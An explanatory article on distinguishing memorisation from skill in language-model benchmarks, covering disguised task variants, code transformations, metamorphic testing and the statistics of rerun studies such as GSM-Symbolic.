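# Telling general skill from memorised answers: testing AI models on disguised versions of the same task

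## What separates a learned skill from a memorised answer, and why can a benchmark score not tell them apart?

Developers and outside evaluators compare AI language models mainly by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers, and the score is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks a model solves. People read a high pass rate as evidence of a skill, so they expect a model that repairs most of the software bugs in a benchmark to be able to repair other bugs too. This inference fails if the training data contained the same tasks and the model produced the answers from memory. One way to check is to rewrite each task so that it looks different but has the same solution, then run the model again.

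In one logic puzzle, an island is home to knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Ann says that Ben is a knave. Ben says that he and Ann are both knights. Ann must be a knight and Ben a knave, because if Ann were lying, Ben would be a knight, and his statement would then make Ann a knight too. In a disguised version, the auditors in an office always tell the truth and the brokers always lie. Okafor says that Lind is a broker, and Lind says that they are both auditors. The same reasoning shows that Okafor is an auditor and Lind is a broker. Knights and knaves have been a stock theme of puzzle books since the 1970s, unlike auditors and brokers. If a model solved only the island version, researchers would suspect that it had memorised the answer, or a routine that depends on the words "knight" and "knave". A single failure could still be a slip, so they run such comparisons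 over hundreds of tasks.

### What a score records

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). They usually then continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning) and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards behaviour that scored well. Benchmark tasks or their solutions can enter the training data at any of these stages, which researchers call contamination.

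SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark released in August 2024, shows why a score can't distinguish skill from memorisation. It consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model usually works on them as an agent, which means a program repeatedly runs the model, carries out its commands and returns the results until the work is finished. To count as successful, a repair must pass the hidden tests that failed because of the bug, without breaking those that passed before. The tests don't check how the model arrived at the repair, so a model that diagnosed the fault gets the same mark as one that reproduced the published repair.

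OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or details of the problem statement word for word, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network could learn the rule for adding two numbers or store the full list of possible sums. Both networks would score 100% on the sums in the list. An evaluator can tell them apart only by testing a sum from outside the list, which a contaminated benchmark doesn't contain.

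### Three things that go by the name of memorisation

Researchers use the word in several senses, as *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) notes, and a disguise does not affect them all alike.

In the narrowest sense, used in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), memorisation means retrieving a token sequence from training almost exactly, which typically works only while the wording of the question stays close to the original. Models can store a surprising amount of text this way. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports getting Claude 3.7 Sonnet to output two whole novels nearly word for word, including *1984*. That novel is an extreme case, though, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that memorisation varied widely between books and between models.

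A model can also reuse a stored solution pattern without repeating its text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave a model the opening line of a function from its training data, let it write the rest, and ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs. They counted the function as memorised if three conditions held: the two versions behaved alike on at least 80% of the inputs, their texts differed substantially, and an earlier copy of the model, saved before it trained on that code, failed to produce the same behaviour. The last condition matters most, because a competent programmer would write many ordinary functions the same way without having seen them. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. The researchers had selected functions with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business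 rules, so the figures are a poor guide to code in general. The results do show that comparing texts is not enough to find stored solutions.

Familiar material can also raise a model's score. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles about famous subjects, with 12 questions on each, and on ten copies of every introduction with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Both versions contained all the information needed to answer. All nine models did worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. The largest fall for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. The models' wrong answers on the invented versions were rarely the real-world ones, as they often should have been if the models were reciting stored facts. Familiar names seem instead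 to have made the text easier to read. For at least two of the models, scores fell about as much on questions whose answer could be copied from the text, so part of the effect may have little to do with reasoning.

All three can occur in a single benchmark. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed SWE-bench Verified tasks to models piece by piece. Human judges found signs of recall in more than 65% of the tasks. The models seemed to recall details ranging from the names of the affected files to the logic of the repair and, in over 18% of tasks, the actual patch or its tests.

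### Why memory and skill overlap

The boundary between memory and skill is blurred even in principle, since a pupil memorises the method for long addition and reuses it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) propose treating recall of an identical task as the extreme case of a wider habit of matching a task to a familiar template and applying its solution. Templates range from those that fit a single task to those that fit so many that most people would call them skills.

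A model can also have both for the same task. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned two models on knights-and-knaves puzzles and measured memorisation as

accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of the solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 puzzles out of 100 and only 40 of those survive the change, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90), or 0.5. The fine-tuned models reached about that level on their hardest training puzzles, those with eight characters. Yet over the same training their accuracy on puzzles they had never met kept rising, and practice on puzzles with one number of characters generally helped with other numbers. For one of the two models, Llama3-8B, the researchers also followed the solved training puzzles over time, and the proportion that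 a small change defeated went down even as the memorisation score went up.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) traced which components inside a model were used to apply a general method and which were used to reproduce memorised noise from its training data. The components for the general method appeared to be a subset of those for the memorised noise, which suggests that the model memorised by building on components it already used to solve the task. If this holds widely, the question of whether a model reasons or remembers will often have no single answer, and it is more useful to ask how much of its score would remain without memorisation.

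### The logic of the check, and what it takes for granted

A semantics-preserving transformation changes how a task or program looks but not what it does or what its correct answer is. Each rewritten version is a variant, and the original together with its variants forms a task family. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) built such families from hacking exercises in which an agent has to recover a hidden string of text. Each family has 24 versions, including the original, and the same line of attack solves all 24. A skill should carry over to the variants, but a memorised answer tied to the original's appearance should not. The evaluator therefore measures the drop, which is the score on the originals minus the score on the variants, in percentage points.

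Inferring memorisation from a drop in score requires two assumptions that the drop cannot confirm. The first is that the variant is as hard as the original for a solver with no memory of either. Longer names, stranger wording or an extra decoding step can all lower the score even when memory plays no part. The second is that the model's performance is otherwise steady. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) separates outright failure at a task from performance that looks adequate but breaks under minor variations. It traces much of this unsteadiness to causes other than stored answers, such as sensitivity to the order in which information arrives.

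The other assumption is that the disguise stops a model from using a memorised answer. A model may translate the variant back into the familiar version and recall the answer, or apply a memorised solution template that fits both versions. Gabay and colleagues tested models on the "muddy children" puzzle, in which each child sees every forehead but its own and has to work out from the others' replies whether it is muddy. They then gave the models the same logic in a story about gymnasts who know everyone's result but their own. Most of the models in their main analysis solved both versions. When each character could see only a random selection of the others, so that the textbook shortcut no longer worked, accuracy fell sharply for every model. They conclude that the models had been relying on the template. The altered puzzle is also harder, as they acknowledge, so the fall is weaker evidence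 than it looks. Changing only the story, though, could not have revealed a template general enough to solve both versions.

Errors in the two assumptions bias the result in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 original tasks and 65 of the variants, a drop of 15 points. If the disguise alone would lower any solver's score by 10 points, memory explains only 5 points of the drop. If the disguise made the tasks no harder, but the model solved 10 of the variants by recognising the originals and recalling their answers, then 25 of its 80 successes on the original tasks relied on memory.

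### Where the idea came from

Software testers worked out the core of the method in the 1990s for a different purpose. They normally need to know a program's correct output to test it, but for many programs that output is hard to determine. In *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), Chen, Cheung and Yiu suggested making new test cases by changing old ones in ways whose effect on the output is known. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. The answer is hard to check on a large network, but if every link works in both directions, swapping the start and the destination must leave the distance the same. A program that returns two different distances has a fault. Testers now call the known relationship between the inputs and outputs a metamorphic relation, the old input a source test case and the new one a follow-up test case (*Metamorphic Testing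 in Autonomous System Simulations*, 2022).

The 1998 paper focuses especially on tests that a program has passed, which most testers set aside as uninformative. Solved benchmark tasks deserve the same attention because the model's success needs explaining. However, a broken relation proves that a conventional program has a bug, whereas a language model may fail a variant for any of the reasons above.

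*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early application to language models, changed the rules of tasks instead of their appearance. Its 11 "counterfactual" tasks included chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start, a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and addition in number bases other than ten. In base 9, 27 + 62 makes 100. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 got between 98% and 100% of two-digit additions right in base 10, and between 23% and 39% in base 9, depending on whether the prompt asked it to think step by step. It could name the next number in base 9 in nine out of ten cases, so it had not simply missed the instruction.

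These figures are too old to describe any current model. The study is now more useful for its cautions, several of which Wu and colleagues raised themselves. Base-9 sums may be slightly harder than base-10 sums because they tend to have more digits. In a logic task where the researchers had replaced "dogs" with "headphones", a model could swap the word back and answer from memory. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88%, compared with almost 100% in base 10, so examples could bring out much of the ability that had seemed to be missing. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Fine-tuning experiments with knights-and-knaves puzzles supported this view in 2024.

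### Why mistakes in either direction are costly

A benchmark score overstates a model's ability when the model recalls answers. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem statement did not ask for, and the model named roughly the right software release for that parameter in its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting them. Anyone who had used those scores to decide how much unfamiliar code to entrust to a model would have trusted it too much.

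A badly built test can hide a model's ability. The same audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed. One set of tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. A careless rewrite of a task can also hide ability, for instance by removing a detail that the solver needs.

With an ordinary skill, such an error only makes a model look worse than it is, but with hacking it can be dangerous, because an evaluator may take a low score on the variants as a sign that the model had only memorised the exercises and poses little threat. Honarvar and colleagues gave each agent 200,000 tokens and three attempts at an answer per run. An agent that uses up its tokens working through a disguise fails the exercise, but this is weak evidence of what it could do to a real system whose code nobody has disguised.

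## How is a task rewritten so that its solution stays the same?

Transformations differ mainly in depth, meaning how much of a task's familiar form they remove. A light one changes some words in the description, and the deepest leave no readable text at all. A short Python function can show the whole range:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    total = 0
    for letter in text:
        if letter in "aeiou":
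            total = total + 1
    return total
```

Suppose a benchmark asks a model to repair a function that counts the vowels in a text letter by letter. The function misses capitals, so `count_vowels("Apple")` returns 1 instead of 2. Exercises like this are common in beginners' programming courses, so the model has many cues for recalling the answer: the wording of the bug report, the function's name, the string "aeiou", and the pattern of a counter inside a loop. A transformation should remove or hide some of these cues without changing the bug.

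### From new words to unreadable code

The smallest change is to reword the task. A bug report that "count_vowels ignores capital letters" might become "the result is too low when the input contains upper-case letters". Rewording the report leaves all the cues in the code unchanged. Chen and colleagues had a language model reword the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified by reordering the information, paraphrasing it and leaving out incidental details. Paraphrasing changes more of a logic puzzle or a maths problem, because the text is the whole task.

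Consistent renaming gives every variable, function and class one new name wherever it appears:

```python
def mirat_osvelk(drun):
    pelko = 0
    for sibren in drun:
        if sibren in "aeiou":
            pelko = pelko + 1
    return pelko
```

The function's purpose is no longer clear from the names, but it is still clear from the string "aeiou", and the loop has the same structure as before. The new names can also be real words. Chen and colleagues split names into parts and replaced each part the same way throughout, so `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite` and "Query" became "Ledger" in other names too. The renamed code reads like an ordinary project about something else.

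The description has to change along with the code, but search-and-replace can damage it. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) changes the names in specifications written in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave. Blind replacement turned "Lamport's Bakery algorithm" into "Lamport's Yodacz algorithm", so *ALIAS* leaves ordinary lower-case words alone unless the model needs the new name to pass the marking. The descriptions stayed readable but kept many clues. Of the 219 meaningful names whose words appeared in the descriptions, 199 still had those words there after the renaming.

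Inserted code leaves the original lines in place and puts distractions between them:

```python
def mirat_osvelk(drun):
    pelko = 0
    if len(drun) < 0:
        # convert the price to euros
        pelko = len(drun) * 7
    for sibren in drun:
        if sibren in "aeiou":
            pelko = pelko + 1
    return pelko
```

A text can't have a negative length, so the new branch never runs, and the comment is nonsense. The vowel string and the loop are still there, but they are no longer part of an unbroken run of lines that a model might recognise. Honarvar and colleagues insert loops, conditions and unused functions at random points. They can make the conditions so complicated that only careful analysis shows the code inside never runs, and that code may reuse names from the real program.

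Reordering only works on a file with several definitions. Chen and colleagues first work out which definitions must come after others for Python to read the file correctly. For example, Python computes a function's default values when it reaches the definition, so anything those values use must be defined earlier. Their program then picks a random order that respects these dependencies. The code inside each function stays the same, but the definitions no longer appear in their familiar order.

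A rewritten implementation does the same job with different code. The body of the vowel counter shrinks to one line:

```python
return sum(letter in "aeiou" for letter in text)
```

Python treats each "true" as 1 when it adds them up, so the total is unchanged. The rewrite removes the counter and the familiar loop but keeps the vowel string. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite only the code closest to each bug, so that a memorised repair would no longer fit.

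Other transformations obscure the order in which a program runs or the data it uses. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (Feng and Saha, 2025) gives the example of a function that returns x + 1 if x is positive and x − 1 otherwise. Control-flow flattening replaces the plain "if … else" with a loop and a numbered state. In state 0 the program tests x and moves to state 1 or state 2, each of which contains one of the two return statements. Data encoding disguises values. In the vowel counter, `letter in "aeiou"` can become `ord(letter) in (97, 101, 105, 111, 117)`, where the numbers are Python's codes for the five vowels. This removes the last obvious cue that the program counts vowels, unless the reader knows the codes.

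Finally, the program text itself can disappear:

```python
exec(bytes.fromhex(
    "646566206d697261745f6f7376656c6b286472756e293a0a"
    "2020202070656c6b6f203d20300a..."))
```

Each pair of digits encodes one character of the renamed function, and the dots stand for the rest of it. Python converts the digits back into text and runs the result. The only cue left is the wrapper, which shows how to undo the encoding. A disguise that the solver must undo before it can read the task is called deep obfuscation. Honarvar and colleagues used PyObfuscator, a ready-made tool that renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the whole program.

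A cipher disguises ordinary text, but the solver has to decode it. For example, moving every letter one place along the alphabet turns "count vowels" into "dpvou wpxfmt". An invented alphabet doesn't always require decoding. In a puzzle that asks the solver to work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from examples, new symbols can hide which language it is while leaving the patterns visible, so the solver can work with the symbols directly.

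This ordering is only a rough guide, because researchers use the same label for very different changes. In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) disguised programs to test a system that writes proofs of correctness. Their example of control-flow flattening is an "if … else" whose two branches do the same thing, a much lighter change than Feng and Saha's loop with a numbered state.

### Checking that the solution has survived

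Even renaming can break a program. In TLA+, the column where a line's symbols begin can affect how the parser groups a formula, so a longer name may change the formula's meaning. For this reason, Bisharat and colleagues kept each new name the same length as the old one, but still only 111 of their 146 renamed specifications passed the checks.

The most direct way to check that a rewritten task keeps its solution is to run a known solution on it. Honarvar and colleagues ran the reference solutions to their hacking exercises on the variants to confirm that they still worked, and had to drop exercises whose solution was faulty or missing. A successful run confirms only that the known solution still works. The rewrite may have blocked other solutions or created a new shortcut.

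With a bug-repair task, researchers can use the project's tests. Chen and colleagues accepted a reordered or rewritten repository only if it met two conditions:

- every test that passed before still passed;
- the tests that exposed the bug still failed.

The second condition is easy to overlook. A language model asked to rewrite the vowel counter might well first convert the text to lower case, as many programmers would. All the old tests would pass, but the bug that was meant to be repaired would already be gone.

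Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If a rewrite returned 0 for any text that began with a capital, the test on "apple" would pass and the test on "Apple" would fail, as they should, but the variant would contain a different bug. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, point out that repairs can also pass a test suite without being correct, for instance by deleting the faulty code or hard-coding the expected values.

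Two expressions can look equivalent but behave differently for some inputs. Feng and Saha disguise `a + 1` in the programming language C as `(a * 4 + 4) / 4` and describe the two as equivalent. They are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but a standard C integer has a largest value of about 2.1 billion, and the disguised version exceeds it during the calculation once `a` passes about 537 million. Tests that use only everyday numbers would miss this difference.

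Symbolic execution covers more cases at once. A program called a symbolic executor runs the code with placeholders instead of actual inputs and records the conditions under which the code takes each path. Feng and Saha used it to judge whether models had restored a disguised program's original behaviour. However, the number of paths can become unmanageable. Each letter in the vowel counter's input either is a vowel or isn't, so a ten-letter text allows 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths. Feng and Saha had to exclude programs with too many paths.

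A model checker works on a description of a system and visits every state that the system can reach. Bisharat and colleagues ran their renamed specifications through TLA+'s parser and then its model checker, TLC. This is far more thorough than a set of tests, but *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) notes that TLC examines only a finite version of a specification, so a protocol that works for three computers might fail for four. Passing also shows only that the listed properties hold, and two different systems can share those properties. Bisharat and colleagues marked models' answers with a stricter comparison, which requires the second system to be able to do everything the first can, and the first to be able to do everything the second can. With only the first requirement, a first system that never does anything would pass.

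Chen and colleagues avoided the problem when renaming by leaving the real repository unchanged. Their software sits between the agent and the code and translates names in both directions. If the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the software searches for `QuerySet`, then puts the disguised names back into the results before the agent sees them. Each name has exactly one counterpart, so the translation can be reversed. The program that runs is the original, so its behaviour cannot have changed. Any mistake must come from the translation, for example if the agent types a word in its ordinary sense that is also a disguised name. To limit this, the software translates back only names it has already shown the agent. The method was built for typed commands, and an agent with richer programming tools would need a new translator.

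Each rewrite by a language model needs to be checked individually, because the model writes every variant afresh and can make a different mistake each time. A renaming program follows a fixed rule, so its designers can look for the cases in which the rule fails. Feng and Saha note that models sometimes produce code that compiles but behaves differently from the original. Text can't be tested by running it, so Chen and colleagues had a second model compare each reworded bug report with the original and restore whatever was missing, after which an engineer reviewed it. They also had people inspect 100 random samples of each kind of transformation.

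Yang and colleagues used a language model to write the disguised tasks and sent each failure back for repair until Verus, a program that checks proofs about code, accepted the result. This produced 266 tasks. Verus confirms that a program meets its specification, so its acceptance means little if the specification requires almost nothing. In another of their datasets, taken from earlier work, Yang and colleagues found many specifications that required so little that proving them was trivial.

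### The same meaning can be harder to work with

All these checks concern behaviour. A variant can pass every one of them and still be more difficult than the original.

Renaming a function can remove part of the task's specification, even though the code behaves identically. A programmer who read only the original code could guess from the name `count_vowels` that capital vowels should count, but nobody could infer that from `mirat_osvelk`. The bug report for the renamed version therefore has to include this information, or the variant will be less well defined than the original task.

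Length is another reason. Models read tokens, not characters, and a common word may be a single token while a random string of the same length breaks into several. Although Bisharat and colleagues matched the number of characters, their specifications grew from an average of 1,457 tokens to 1,630, or about 12%. If a test limits how much a model may write, an answer full of awkward names is more likely to reach the limit.

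De Koning and colleagues tried to keep difficulty steady by using only changes that human judges had rated as natural. For instance, they replaced variable names with synonyms or acronyms, and excluded transformations that produced code no programmer would write. They did this because odd-looking code may cause errors even in a model that has memorised nothing. But natural variants stay closer to the original, and a synonym may be enough to trigger the memorised answer. An evaluator who wants to remove every cue has to accept stranger code, and then needs another way to measure how much the strangeness itself lowers performance.

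### When the answer changes too

Some researchers change the answer on purpose, so that a memorised one no longer works. For example, a model may have memorised that `count_vowels("banana")` returns 3. If the question uses "sequoia" instead, the correct answer is 5. The same method solves both questions, but their answers differ, so the new question is not a variant in the sense used here.

Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, apply this idea to whole code repositories. Their benchmark, RepoReason, takes the tests that come with seven Python projects and hides the expected value in each. A test might state that a cache should contain 5 items. The agent sees the test without the 5 and has to work the number out by reading the code. Since the original tests are public, the researchers first alter them by what they call execution-driven mutation:

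1. A language model renames variables, restructures the test and removes comments. In the same step it changes constants and input data, but it must keep the same sequence of calls to the project's code.
2. The model replaces the test's expected values with commands that print the actual ones.
3. The researchers run the altered test and record what it prints. These values become the new correct answers.
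4. The model writes the values back into the test in the style of the original.
5. The researchers keep the result only if it runs without errors, the new values pass, and the sequence of calls matches the original.

The correct answer comes from running the code, so the language model can't make the answer key wrong by miscalculating, even if it chooses a strange input. The researchers also discard values that could differ between runs, such as times and memory addresses.

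Li and colleagues tested the effect of mutation on one model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which answered 73.15% of the questions correctly on the original code and 60.96% on the mutated code. They attribute the difference to memorisation. That is plausible, but the test doesn't separate memorisation from other causes, because the mutation changes names, structure, comments and values together, and the same call with a new input can make the program run many more steps. They also report that 10.71% of questions went from right to wrong. Accuracy fell by 12.19 points, which would be impossible if both figures covered the same questions, so the figures presumably come from different sets.

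Changing the values in a task, unlike disguising it, makes a memorised answer useless even if the model recognises the task, but it may also make the task harder or easier.

### Measuring how far a rewrite has gone

Researchers usually assume that a transformation changes a task as much as its description implies. This is risky when a language model does the rewriting, because it may make only small changes when asked for a drastic paraphrase. If the model under test then does well, it may appear robust to drastic paraphrasing when it was tested only on small changes.

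In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) measures each rewrite after making it. The study changes 100 school maths problems in seven ways, each at five levels of severity. Six of the changes keep the answer the same: rewording, typing errors, altered layout, irrelevant sentences, extra padding, and added instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the right response is to say so.

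For the first five, the level depends on how much of the text has changed. The formula is

magnitude = 1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters in the two versions and T is their combined length. If both have 100 characters and 60 of them match, the magnitude is 1 − 120/200, or 0.4. Each type of change has its own bands, and the band into which a rewrite falls decides its level. A rewrite requested at level 3 that turns out to be a level 2 is recorded as level 2. Conflicting instructions have a separate scale, from a mild suggestion at level 1 to a supposed administrator's command at level 5. The five levels of unanswerable questions are simply different kinds, such as a missing number or an impossible premise.

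Each candidate also had to pass automatic checks that it had kept the quantities and the meaning, though changes of layout, which leave every word in place, were not checked for meaning. For unanswerable questions, a language model instead confirmed that no answer existed. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. More than a fifth failed, so the rewrites would have been unreliable without these checks.

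Golsefid ran four models on the set and looked for the level at which each one collapsed, meaning that its accuracy fell below 80% of its own score on the unchanged problems:

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | none | none | none | none |
| Typing errors | none | none | none | 2 |
| Altered layout | none | none | none | none |
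| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | 1 | none |
| Extra padding | none | none | 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable question | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

None of the four models collapsed under rewording, even at the highest level. The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also withstood every other change to the text that left the task unchanged. All four collapsed when the added instructions contradicted the task. An average over all seven types of change would obscure these differences and make o4-mini look generally weak under heavy disguise. Its average falls from 98% on the unchanged problems to 65% at level 5, mostly because of questions with an impossible premise, which don't test whether a skill survives a change of appearance. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini each recognised the impossible premise less than a tenth of the time.

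Golsefid also calculates a score called stability, in which each test counts in proportion to its magnitude. Suppose a model passes two tests with a magnitude of 0.1 each and fails one with a magnitude of 0.4. Its accuracy is two thirds, but its stability is 0.2/0.6, or one third, because it failed where the change was greatest. o4-mini's stability under rewording was 0.965, close to its accuracy of 0.98 on the originals.

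The results come from easy problems and models that are now well behind the best, and nobody compared the automatic judges' decisions with those of people. The practice of recording what a rewrite achieved is the more lasting contribution. The measure is only a partial guide to depth, because it counts changed characters, not the cues that were removed. Adding a paragraph of padding can produce a high score even though every word of the original remains. The vowel counter written as digits would also score highly, although one short command turns it back into readable code.

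## Do new numbers and new wording in maths problems expose memorisation?

School maths problems are easy to change in bulk. A program can replace the numbers in a question, calculate the new answer and repeat this thousands of times. In the best-known test of this kind, from October 2024, Apple researchers concluded that language models were probably matching patterns instead of reasoning. Later analyses found that the same test gave much weaker evidence for this conclusion. Most of their objections apply to any comparison between original and changed tasks.

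### From one question to fifty

GSM8K is a collection of nearly 9,000 school maths problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from its test set into templates. In one question, a woman gets out toys for her nephew: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, and the solver has to work out how many balls were in the tube. The template replaces the names and numbers with blanks and stores the answer as a formula:

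balls = total − blocks − animals − rings.

A program fills the blanks at random, within conditions that keep the question sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. The researchers generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 test sets of 100 questions. They read ten versions of every template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

Changing the names in a problem leaves the answer the same, but changing the numbers gives a new answer that is found by the same method. A model that repeats the old answer, 14, after the numbers change will be wrong.

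Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, which are now more than two years old. The results for six of them show the range, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
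| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on average on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names had little effect, and most of the drop came with the new numbers. The researchers suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also made questions longer, for instance by adding a second price change to a problem about the cost of a phone call, and most models did worse with each added step. They concluded that the models' reasoning was fragile and might be closer to "sophisticated pattern matching" than to logic.

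### Chance and larger numbers

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a critique on the blog of a machine-learning conference, asks how much of this chance could explain. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found it striking that a model's score varied from one set of 100 questions to the next, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. But some variation is unavoidable. If a model has the same probability p of solving each of N questions, the standard deviation of the number it solves is

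√(N × p × (1 − p)).

With 100 questions and p = 0.8, the expected standard deviation is 4, so any score from about 72 to 88 would be ordinary. Gemma2-9B's scores varied less, with a standard deviation of about 3. This would be expected if some questions are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard, because chance then has less effect on the score.

The score on the originals is also uncertain, and there is only one set of originals. A score of 88 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 80% and 93%, a range that includes the 82.1% Phi-3.5-mini averaged on the new versions. In the critique's separate tests of each model, three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time.

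The new questions may also have been harder. The original toy problem had a total of 62 and a tube of 14 balls. The template drew totals between 100 and 500 and put between 85 and 200 balls in the tube, so it could never have produced the original question. ICLR Blogposts measured how often two small models correctly added numbers of different lengths. By this estimate, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges, and 86.6% of the time with smaller numbers closer to the original ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's whole fall of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8B-Instruct the difference was only 0.8 points. The estimate covers a single template, so it shows that larger numbers could explain a fall of this size, but not that they did.

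Mirzadeh and colleagues doubt that arithmetic errors explain much of the drop, because models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. They checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote down and found that 98.9% were correct on the original problems and 98.3% on the new versions. But this small difference grows over several steps. If a solution takes four calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, 95.7% of solutions would be correct on the originals and 93.4% on the new versions. That would explain roughly 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

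### Why fifty versions are not fifty tasks

GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 questions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the versions of one template share a method, and a model that solves one will usually solve the others. In a later rerun, gemma-2-27b-it got either every version right or every version wrong for 56 of the 100 templates. For those templates, the answers after the first added no information.

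Statisticians call such a group of related results a cluster, and a standard formula estimates how many independent questions the whole set is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of questions, m is the number of versions per template, and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose ρ is 0.6. Ten versions of each of 100 templates make 1,000 questions, but they are worth only about 156 independent ones. Fifty versions of each make 5,000 questions, worth about 164. An evaluator who wants a more precise result needs more templates, because more versions of the same ones hardly help.

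A simple way to respect the clusters is to resample by template, a form of what statisticians call bootstrapping:

1. Draw 100 templates at random from the 100 available, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each template drawn, take the original question and all its versions together.
3. Calculate the drop for this sample.
4. Repeat the draw a few thousand times.

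The middle 95% of the resulting drops gives a range for the true drop. If the range includes zero, the data are compatible with no drop. Drawing individual questions instead would treat 50 near-copies as independent evidence and make the range far too narrow.

Comparing each original with its own variants also makes an effect easier to detect, because it removes differences in difficulty between tasks. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 originals and 72 of 100 variants, one for each original. If an evaluator treats these as two unrelated sets of questions, chance alone would produce a gap of 8 or more in either direction about 18% of the time. If the evaluator instead matches each variant to its original, they might find that 10 tasks went from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. The other 88 didn't change, so they give no evidence about the direction of the effect. If the disguise made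 no difference, each of the 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur only about 4% of the time.

### What the rerun found

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, applied these ideas to 20 of the 25 models, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. They put the original questions and the 5,000 new versions to each model again. They then fitted a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates an overall effect while giving every template its own level of difficulty:

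log-odds of a correct answer = difficulty of the template + b × (1 for a new version, 0 for the original).

The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and b is the change in the logarithm of those odds on the new versions. The researchers resampled the templates 2,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in b.

Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, but the difference was significant for only eight. Even that number may be too high, because 20 tests at the 5% level should produce about one false positive if none of the differences is real. After a correction for multiple tests, only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant.

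The rerun also casts doubt on some of the 2024 figures. In the original table, five pairs of related models have exactly the same average on the new versions, even where their scores on the originals are far apart. Gemma-7b, which had the largest fall in that table (24.4 points), is in one of these pairs. In the rerun, it scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the new versions. Some other scores differed by 20 points or more between the two studies, and Długosz and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes in the published model files.

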